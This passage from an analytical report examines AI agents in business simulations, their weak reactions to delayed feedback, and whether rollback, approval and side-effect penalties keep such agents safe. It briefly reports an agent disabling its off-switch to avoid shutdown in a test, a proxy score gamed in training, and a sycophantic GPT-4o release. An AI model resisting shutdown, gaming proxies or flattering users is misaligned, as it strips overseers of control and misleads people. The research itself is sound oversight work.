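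Comparing the versions is a stricter test. If agents were responding to lost customers, they should have added more cover after day 14 in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones. None of the nine models clearly did. Claude Fable 5.1 added 13 percentage points of cover in customer-loss quarters and 26 in normal ones, though someone who saw only one customer-loss quarter might have mistaken the increase for learning.

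Cover is also expensive when customers don't react. In trials of a smaller open model on one business, new instructions that included permanent cover for everyone raised profit by about $10,600 in customer-loss quarters but lowered it by about $9,300 in normal ones. The instructions also changed a stock rule, so cover may not explain the whole difference. Still, a wrong diagnosis could lose nearly as much as a correct one gains. That risk may justify waiting for a few more deliveries, but it doesn't justify waiting five weeks.

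### Notes that don't change the orders

The same nine models also bought too little. Each bought between 5% and 42% less produce by weight than a fixed buying rule did, and every model earned less in the runs where it bought less. Empty shelves hide demand, which may explain part of this, but the agents also ignored their own estimates. In 107 of the 136 cases where an agent had written down a numerical forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount.

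In one run, GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row and planned to order modestly more. It still ordered too little, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

The simulator can restore any past morning exactly and continue with a different decision. Bansal and colleagues used this to test 50 notes in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had called for more stock after a week of frequent shortages. The agents had placed larger orders after only eight of these notes. When the researchers went back and placed the orders the agents had called for, the value of the business at the end of the quarter rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. These gains are large for wholesalers in this simulation, whose profit margin is about 3%.

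An operator could reduce this problem with an ordinary program that compares each order with the agent's latest written forecast and, if the order is much smaller, requires a reason before sending it. The forecast could still be wrong, but the agent would have to revise it or act on it.

Gemini 4 Argon often failed to save notes because it tried to write more text at once than its notebook accepted. The system rejected 1,949 notes, and the agent fixed fewer than half of them the same day. In 15 of its 54 runs, it worked for at least 40 days in a row without saving anything, and it did far worse than usual in those runs.

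### How simple rules compare

The fixed buying rule in SMB Bench is a short program without a language model. It reads the past 14 days of sales, corrects for hours when shelves were empty, and checks the stock on hand and on the way. It then orders enough for the regular customers, the delivery time and another day and a half. It keeps no notes, and its method never changes.

Only three of 16 models earned more than this rule on average over all the quarters. GPT-6 Astra made $7,749, Gemini 4 Carbon $7,703 and Claude Fable 5.2 $7,275, compared with $6,412 for the rule. The weakest model, GPT-6 Luna, lost $8,667. A more elaborate program based on wholesalers' usual practices made $10,795, more than any model. The following table compares normal quarters with the average of the two changed versions:

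| Buyer | Profit in normal quarters | Profit in changed quarters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12,545 | $4,640 | −$7,905 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $10,331 | $2,941 | −$7,390 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10,145 | $6,551 | −$3,594 |
| Fixed buying rule | $10,051 | $4,592 | −$5,459 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | −$12,741 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $9,346 | $6,881 | −$2,465 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $7,745 | −$8,426 | −$16,171 |

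Claude Opus 5.5 earned almost as much as the rule in normal quarters but almost $8,000 less in changed ones. An operator who tested it only under stable conditions would have missed this weakness. Claude Fable 5.2 did best in normal quarters but earned only $48 more than the rule in changed ones.

The fixed rule can't adapt, but its profit fell less in the changed quarters than the profits of 13 of the 16 models did. A likely reason is that it bought enough to avoid many of the shortages that drove customers away. When feedback is slow, a decent safety margin can help more than a good explanation of what went wrong.

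Other simulations give similar results. The simulated company in CEO-Bench sells software subscriptions and starts with $1 million. Mistakes in quality or support show up weeks later, when customers cancel. Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and only three models ever finished with more than $1 million. Claude Fable 5 had the highest result, $12.6 million. A rule that kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few customer groups and adjusted computing capacity to recent use ended with $15.8 million. One good run was also weak evidence of skill, since GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. The models in SMB Bench are newer, so the CEO-Bench ranking is probably out of date.

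In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents ran 20 vending machines from one shared warehouse for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. New stock takes about three days to arrive, and each visit to refill a machine costs 35 yuan. All 15 runs by five models made money, but four of the models finished with averages between 92,000 and 148,000 yuan, less than the 211,000 earned by a rule based on standard inventory formulas. The fifth, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 309,000 and beat the rule in all three of its runs. The same model earned less than SMB Bench's fixed rule, so results from one benchmark aren't enough to tell whether a model is better than a rule.

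In Business Arena, where agents run a cross-border shop, Pan and colleagues found that 51% of runs lost money. The best model turned $80,000 into about $188,000 on average, while the best strategy designed by experts reached $436,000. That strategy kept updating its estimates of demand and used them to set prices, advertising and stock.

The rules had an advantage in these comparisons because people who understood the task wrote them. Chen and colleagues tried many settings for their rule in the simulator and reported the best, while each model had to learn the business during its run. The results don't show that a rule would do better than an agent in an unfamiliar market. But an operator with a well-understood stock problem can use the same formulas, and should require an agent to beat them before handing it the decisions. The rules also cost almost nothing to run, whereas GPT-6 Astra used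 $213 of model time per quarter in SMB Bench to earn $1,337 more than the fixed rule.

### Whether experience helps

In AutoVend, Shi and colleagues compared how fast each agent's assets grew on days 16 to 45 and on days 136 to 165. Average growth was slower in the later period for all five models, and growth was slower in 13 of the 15 individual runs, even though the agents had seen more results by then and should have done better.

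Several agents improved in some areas, such as pricing or waste. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash earned more gross profit in the later period, but higher warehouse and visiting costs offset most of the gain. The weather, the holidays and the agents' stocks also differed between the two periods. The slowdown therefore doesn't prove that feedback was useless, but it gives little reason to assume that an agent will improve just by running a business for longer.

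Some agents repeated decisions that their records should have ruled out. Between days 136 and 169, Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, including some that had sold nothing in that period. The warehouse already held 2,158 units of one of them. GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send out more units of a product than it had, corrected the mistake immediately, and submitted the same impossible plan five days later.

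DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, in contrast, reacted too readily to a small change. It visited one of its machines on two consecutive days. The machine earned about 5 yuan between the visits, and the agent added only four units on the second. Each visit cost 35 yuan, so waiting would have been cheaper.

Agents can also recover from serious mistakes. In one Business Arena run, GPT-5.5 had no cash left on day 19 and about $90,000 tied up in stock, including two slow-selling products. It stopped the program it had been using, sold off the slow stock, paused its advertising and raised prices that were too low to cover its costs. Running out of cash is an unusually clear signal, though, much stronger than a gradual fall in customers' orders.

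In CEO-Bench, the stronger models wrote more contingency plans and, early on, forecast their cash four weeks ahead more accurately. Claude Fable 5 was still revising its strategy late in its best run, while Claude Opus 4.7 soon settled into cutting costs and waiting. This fits the idea that learning from delayed results requires continued experiments. But Chen and colleagues compared only a few models, and a company that is doing well can also afford more experiments.

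### Training an agent to follow through

Bansal and colleagues also tried to train open-weight Qwen models to handle delayed effects. They first rewarded individual restocking decisions with a short-term score, another proxy that failed once an agent optimized it. The score rose, but profit over the full 90 days fell because the products share delivery fees and cash.

A model trained to copy 65,235 actions from the 44 most profitable runs by stronger models broke down in 17 of 24 tests because of errors such as malformed commands. It never earned more than the run it was continuing. Copying may have failed because the training data left out the stronger models' private reasoning.

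A third method trained Qwen3.8-27B on the consequences of its own decisions. The simulator restored a morning between days 60 and 85 of an old run by a stronger model, and Qwen completed the quarter four times from that point. It received a reward each time it earned more than the stronger model had. All the versions shared the same history and the same random events afterward, so market luck didn't distort the comparison. The training used only 64 of these continuations.

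The researchers tested the model on a business that they had not used for training or for adjusting the instructions. They ran the trained and untrained versions for 12 quarters each with identical instructions:

| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that recognized hidden demand after a stockout | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Times the agent turned cover off again, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
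| Quarters with a loss above $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average result | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training hardly changed what the model recognized, but it made the model stick to its decisions. The financial benefit is uncertain because the $1,489 difference has a standard error of $1,133, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in either direction about one time in five. The trained model still lost money, while GPT-6 Astra made $1,969 on the same business.

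The untrained model's worst quarter shows why consistency matters. After one short delivery, a customer placed a normal order for onions. The model concluded from this single order that shortages did no harm, and over two days it gave 31 instructions to turn cover off. The business then delivered 441 kg too little over the quarter. By the end, short deliveries had reduced later orders so much that the final accounts included a $4,177 charge for lost customers.

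Keeping cover on exposed a different mistake. The trained model held less than a day's worth of stock on average, although its suppliers took about 1.3 days to deliver. It therefore made emergency purchases on 72 of the 90 days and spent $11,868 on them per quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. For about 90% of this spending, a normal wholesale offer had been available and affordable. In five of the 12 quarters, the model ran so short of cash that the cover failed.

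The researchers may have contributed by telling the model to stock no more of each product than it could sell before the price dropped. For 12 of the 20 products, the price dropped after two days. This limit was meant to prevent waste, but it can leave too little stock to last until the next delivery.

### How far these results carry over

Underreaction is as well documented in these simulations as overreaction. Agents left customers unprotected and bought less than they had forecast, but they also paid for protection after the danger had passed. In the forecasting experiments, GPT-4 also responded too little to real changes. An operator therefore has to find out whether a particular agent underreacts or overreacts, and on which decisions.

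Underreaction may cost less in ordinary business than in the benchmarks, because the benchmarks' designers chose changes that matter. Bansal and colleagues considered 42 possible tasks and rejected kinds of change that did little harm to a buyer who ignored them, including a general drop in demand. Deb and Krishnan likewise discarded games with too little disruption and deliberately included many with several disruptions at once. In a real shop, many changes are small enough to ignore, and an agent that responds to all of them may spend more than it saves.

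Simulated customers follow formulas written by people. AutoVend's formulas are based on sales records from 99 real vending machines. Shi and colleagues tested them on eight weeks of sales not used to fit them. The predictions of each machine's weekly sales were off by 47% on average, compared with 56% for a forecast that repeated the machine's recent average. They did not test the formulas' assumptions about how customers respond to prices and weather, so a pricing strategy that works in AutoVend may fail with real customers.

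STOCKTAKE, SMB Bench and AutoVend also leave out reporting delay, a major problem in advertising. Their agents have to wait for deliveries and customers' reactions, but they get complete sales figures as soon as each day or week ends. A good score in these simulations therefore doesn't show that an agent would avoid cutting a healthy ad budget when half of a day's orders haven't been reported yet.

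Accounts from live businesses don't yet fill this gap. *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) lists confident mistakes, noisy alerts and conversion lag as lessons from building such an agent. These match the problems in the simulations, but Newman doesn't measure them. Digiday interviewed an advertising technology executive whose company let an agent buy ads in a limited test. The company ended the test because of the potential for misuse, not because of late or noisy results. Measurements exist for Kuaishou's live system, but its language model doesn't place the bids, so the system's success is weak evidence about an agent that makes every decision itself.

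## Why being able to undo an action does not by itself make the loop safe

An operator worried about late and noisy results could require a person to approve every change, or let the agent act and correct its mistakes afterwards. The second option seems reasonable in the shop because most of the agent's actions are reversible, meaning that someone can restore the earlier settings. The agent can change a bid, a budget or a page back within minutes.

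### The case for acting first

One argument for letting an agent act without prior approval is that if each action is small, logged and reversible by the agent, no single mistake should do much damage, and anyone who finds a mistake can correct it. Asking a person first would then add delay and expense but prevent little harm.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives a theoretical analysis of agents that receive new instructions halfway through a task. An agent that has only read data and made exactly reversible changes can adapt with almost no penalty. If it has booked a ticket, it may have to pay a fee to cancel. If it has made a payment that has settled, it can't fully adapt at all. A better planner or a more capable model doesn't help, so the paper concludes that an agent's flexibility "is bounded by its reversibility."

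Prior approval is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that constant approval requests tire people and lead them to consent without really checking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of its coding agent let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic argues that people need to be able to intervene when it matters, but don't need to approve every action to do so.

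The same report contains the most encouraging figure for this view. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public interface. A tool call is a model's request to use a program, for example to read a file or send a message. Anthropic's model, Claude, classified the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Anthropic couldn't tell whether the calls had real effects or were part of a test, and almost half came from software engineering, where people usually keep earlier versions of their files. Even if only 0.8% of an agent's calls are irreversible, an agent that makes 100 independent calls a day has a 55% chance of making at least one irreversible call that day.

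The more serious limit is that Claude judged each call separately, because Anthropic couldn't link the calls into sequences. A series of price changes can drive a customer away for good even if the agent could easily reverse each one.

Undoing an action works as a safeguard only if four conditions hold, and delayed feedback makes each of them harder to meet. Someone must notice the harm in time and find the action that caused it. Restoring the old setting must also restore the old results, and the decision to undo must not itself be a reaction to noise.

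### Harm that nobody has noticed yet

Suppose a new page lowers the shop's orders by a fifth, from 20 a day to 16. The agent waits seven days for each cohort's orders and then needs about 14 more days of data to distinguish the fall from noise. (The more exact calculation earlier gives a total delay of about 24 days.) In 21 days, the agent makes 21 further changes and the shop loses about 84 orders. The agent could have restored the old page on any of those days, but it didn't yet have enough data to give it a good reason to.

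Making smaller changes can increase the loss, because a small fall in orders takes much longer to detect. If a page lowered orders by only a tenth, the shop would lose about 128 orders, including those lost during the seven-day lag.

Logging doesn't shorten this delay, because a log records the agent's action immediately but not the effects that come later. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers, guides and other documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records for monitoring, but only two clearly showed a way to recover from a wrong action. Some systems may have recovery tools that their documents don't mention.

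### Finding the change to undo

When the agent detects the fall, its log contains the harmful change and 21 later ones. The CUSUM score gives a rough date for the start of the fall, but noise can shift that date by several days. Suppose this leaves seven changes that could have caused the fall. If the agent undoes them one at a time and needs three weeks to judge each attempt, it will make three wrong guesses on average and lose about 84 more orders with each wrong guess. It could undo all seven at once, but it would lose any improvements among them.

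Zhai and colleagues propose going back to the point just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions. In 1,008 test runs with a language model, this produced results about as good as starting over, which discarded 14.6 times as many completed steps. But in those tests a user stated what had to change, and each revision directly contradicted a particular earlier action. When an agent sees only that orders have fallen, it can't tell from the fall alone which action to undo.

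### When the old setting doesn't restore the old results

If the 84 lost orders would have come from different people, and a quarter of them would have ordered again every month for a year, the shop loses another 252 orders even if it restores the old page on day 21. In SMB Bench, the simulated food wholesaler, customers kept ordering less for weeks after a short delivery. By the time OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o, people had already received advice from the sycophantic version.

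Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes of action that take such effects into account:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
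| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone |

They applied these classes to 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 tools that can change something, they classed 115, or 57%, as irreversible. Anthropic's figure is much lower partly because it is based on how often agents use each tool, and most of their calls may be to read and edit files. The classes are still drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with AI help, he agreed with 75 of the ratings and chose a more severe class for 67 others.

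An action can be undone exactly only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. A new page or price fails the last condition as soon as a customer sees it. The longer the agent waits, the more outsiders are involved, with 1,000 clicks after a day and 21,000 after three weeks.

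Waghmare and Sufi also tested undoing an agent's edit after someone had done further work. Restoring a saved copy of the file erased the other person's later edits in all eight tests that included such edits. A more careful method removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's when the two were in separate paragraphs. If both edits affected the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

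In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a check against the original state would have missed the loss. In Git, a system that stores successive versions of files, going back one version removed a colleague's later change from the current history and kept the agent's mistake. These tests used small artificial examples, so they don't show how often an undo fails in practice. Restoring the shop's settings from three weeks ago carries the same danger, because it would erase the changes made since then.

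### When the undo is the mistake

An agent can also undo a change that did no harm. If it reverses its latest change after every bad day, regression to the mean will usually make the undo seem to have worked, even if it discarded a good change.

Delayed feedback can lead an agent to follow a correct undo with several unnecessary ones. Suppose the agent restores the old page on day 21. It judges each cohort after a week, so for the next seven days its results will still come from people who saw the bad page. If it concludes that the undo failed and reverses another change each morning, it will have reversed seven more changes before the first results from the restored page arrive. The agent therefore has to record an undo as a pending action, like any other, and wait for its results.

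### Whether formal measures count the time to notice

AI researchers have tried to give agents a built-in reason to avoid irreversible actions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

r − β·d

Here r is the reward for the task, β is the weight of the penalty, and d measures how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline. In relative reachability, d is the average over all possible states s of

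max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

where R(x, s) is between 0 and 1 and is higher if the agent can get from state x to state s quickly.

Suppose the shop has four possible states: the old or new page, with or without its regular customers. If we ignore how long each move takes, the agent can reach all four states while the customers remain. After they leave for good, it can reach only two, so d is 0.5. The measure penalizes losing the customers but not switching the page alone, and switching the page back doesn't remove the penalty.

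Whether delayed effects count against an agent depends on the baseline its actions are compared with. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent irreversible events it should leave alone, such as a restaurant guest eating sushi. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, but this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it falls off and breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the damage doesn't count against the agent.

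The solution is to predict two futures, one with the action and one without it, assuming that the agent does nothing afterwards. The comparison then includes the broken vase. In the shop, the agent would have to predict that customers will leave because of the new page. An agent that could do this reliably wouldn't need to wait for the orders. The measure accounts for slow effects that the agent can foresee, but not for the time it takes to discover an effect it didn't foresee.

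Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, penalize an action for changing how well the agent could pursue other goals. The penalty, which they call attainable utility preservation, is the sum over a set of goals of

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

where Q is the most future reward the agent could earn toward that goal after action a, or after doing nothing, in state s. The goals can be random. In small simulated worlds, five random goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects, because damage to the surroundings gets in the way of many goals at once.

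The paper describes the design of an agent as a repeated game, in which people see the agent's mistakes and correct its objective. But its penalty has no term for how long people take to notice those mistakes. In one test, the agent would be shut down unless it disabled its off-switch within two steps, and that delay was enough to defeat the simplest version of the penalty. If the agent did nothing for one step, it could still disable the switch in the next, so doing nothing now and disabling the switch now looked almost equally good. At the discount factor used in the paper, the penalty in the worked example is 1, whereas a comparison with an actual shutdown would give 250.

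They suggest looking further ahead, and the planning agents in their experiments looked nine steps ahead. In a daily loop that would be nine days, so the agent would miss a customer who leaves after two weeks. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on this method by adjusting the weight of the penalty during use, with guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Late results would presumably slow this adjustment, since the agent has to learn that an outcome was bad before it can become more cautious.

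Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, do include the time until a correction. Their agent is unsure what its designers want and learns the true goal only later. The best policy maximizes the sum of two parts, both discounted for time:

expected reward before the correction + ability to pursue a range of goals afterwards

If the chance p of a correction is the same every day, the agent gives the daily penalty for lost ability a weight of p/(1 − p). The weight is 1 if the correction takes two days on average, but only 1/20 if it takes 21 days. A longer average wait therefore makes this agent put less weight on keeping its options open, because it collects reward for longer before the correction. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives an agent extra reward for remaining able to do later tasks and, according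 to Turner and colleagues, also assumes a constant chance of correction.

In the 2022 model, the designers reveal the true goal with certainty, at a time that doesn't depend on what the agent has done. Nobody does this for the shop's agent, so it has to infer its mistake from noisy orders, and every further change makes the mistake harder to find.

Other methods learn from experience which actions are reversible. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a program to guess which of two events came first. If the events always occur in the same order, as when a vase is seen whole and then broken, the agent probably can't reverse what happened between them. In the shop's records, high bids come both before and after low ones, so bid changes would look reversible regardless of their effect on customers.

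*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticizes this method for considering only a fixed span of time, which misses recoveries that take longer. A short span could also miss harm that develops slowly. The newer method lets the operator choose how many steps to consider, but neither method measures how long an error goes unnoticed.

### How well rollback works in practice

Few studies of agents cover rollback, which means returning to an earlier state. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 included any form of rollback, while 269 covered retrieving stored information. Of the 27, some restore the agent's own stored facts, some reverse a half-finished task, and some deal with effects on the outside world, such as a payment. The last kind is the rarest, and it matters most to a shop.

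The survey also argues that every action should be linked to the stored records that justified it. If the shop's agent later finds that it used a wrong figure for late orders, it could look up every budget change that relied on that figure. These links help less when the records were right but customers disliked the new page.

Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, examined public evidence on 50 agent systems, most of them for coding, including 128 reports of people using a recovery feature in real work. The feature fully recovered the work in 19 cases, partly in 54 and failed in 45, with the rest unclear. Rollback fully succeeded in only one of 15 cases. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it.

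People mostly file such reports when something breaks, so these numbers aren't failure rates. This bias doesn't as easily explain why none of the 38 systems outside the research group offered a general way to compensate for an agent's actions in external systems. A shop's operator would have to build one, such as a process for writing to customers who saw a wrong price.

### Capping what an unjudged action can cost

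Reversibility is still valuable because it stops the harm once someone has found it. A page that the agent can restore costs the shop 84 orders, while one that it can't restore costs four orders a day indefinitely. The operator therefore has to limit exposure, which is how much money or how many people an action affects before anyone knows its result. The condition is

loss per day × (feedback lag + detection delay) < tolerable loss

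The loss per day should be the worst that is still plausible, including later orders from customers who won't come back.

A common way to limit exposure is a staged rollout, which shows a change to a few people first. The following table excludes lost future orders and assumes all orders arrive within a week. Its detection delays come from the earlier formula, with one false alarm a year and a minimum delay of one day.

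| Share of clicks sent to the new page | Orders lost if the page lowers orders by 20% | Orders lost if the page stops all orders |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 × (7 + 14) = 84 | 20 × (7 + 1) = 160 |
| 50% | 2 × (7 + 28) = 70 | 10 × (7 + 1) = 80 |
| 10% | 0.4 × (7 + 140) = 59 | 2 × (7 + 3) = 20 |

A smaller share reduces the daily loss but also gives the agent fewer orders to judge by. For the 20% fall, the detection delay grows as fast as the daily loss shrinks, so the shop loses about 56 orders during detection whatever the share. Only the loss during the seven-day lag gets smaller. Starting with a few visitors therefore protects the shop well against a disaster but poorly against a moderate fall.

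The agent can lower the risk further by undoing the change before it knows the result. Suppose it shows the new page to 10% of visitors for three days, then restores the old page while the orders come in. A page as good as the old one would bring six orders on average, with about a 1 in 400 chance of bringing none. If there are no orders, the agent drops the page, having lost about six orders instead of the 160 it would have lost with a full launch.

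If the results look normal, the agent can launch the page fully and keep monitoring it. A moderate fall could still mean 84 lost orders. An operator who can't accept that loss should either use a faster signal that reliably predicts orders or not allow the change.

The operator also has to limit how many changes the agent makes before the earlier ones have been evaluated. An agent that makes one change a day will have made seven by the time it has a week of order data on the first. If each change lowered orders by a fifth, 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the original orders would remain.

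Suppose each change could lose up to 84 orders before the agent detects the harm, and the operator can tolerate a total loss of 168. The agent can then have at most two unjudged changes at a time. Since each takes 21 days to judge, it can make about one change every ten days. With a limit of one, it would also know which change to undo if orders fell, unless something outside the shop had caused the fall.

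### What waiting costs

These limits also delay good changes. If the new page would raise orders by a fifth, the ten-day trial forgoes about 39 extra orders. If the page would stop all orders, the trial saves about 154. Counting only these two cases, the trial is worthwhile if a total failure is at least a quarter as likely as the improvement. For many changes, a total failure is less likely than that, especially if the agent can place a test order to check that the page works.

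Blocking actions that are hard to reverse can also prevent an agent from doing its job. *POLAR*, by Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), looks for a sequence of steps that would undo each proposed action. It scores the sequence from 0 to 1 by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. The score rates a possible recovery but doesn't prove that it would succeed.

Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. They rose for four of the six models on airline tasks but fell for five of the six on retail tasks, in one case from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure completed tasks and don't directly count the harm that blocking prevented, so some of the drops in score may have been worth accepting.

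Attainable utility preservation has a related weakness in a business. It penalizes actions by comparing them with doing nothing, so doing nothing has a penalty of zero even though it can do the shop lasting harm. If stock is running out and the agent waits for clearer evidence of demand, customers may find another supplier. Waiting must therefore meet the same condition: the daily loss from doing nothing, multiplied by the days until the agent acts, must stay below what the shop can tolerate.

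Sometimes an irreversible action is the safer choice. In STOCKTAKE, the simulated electronics importer, holding 20 extra units for a week costs as much as missing one sale. A modest order placed too early could therefore cost much less than waiting until the agent was sure, even if the agent couldn't cancel the order.
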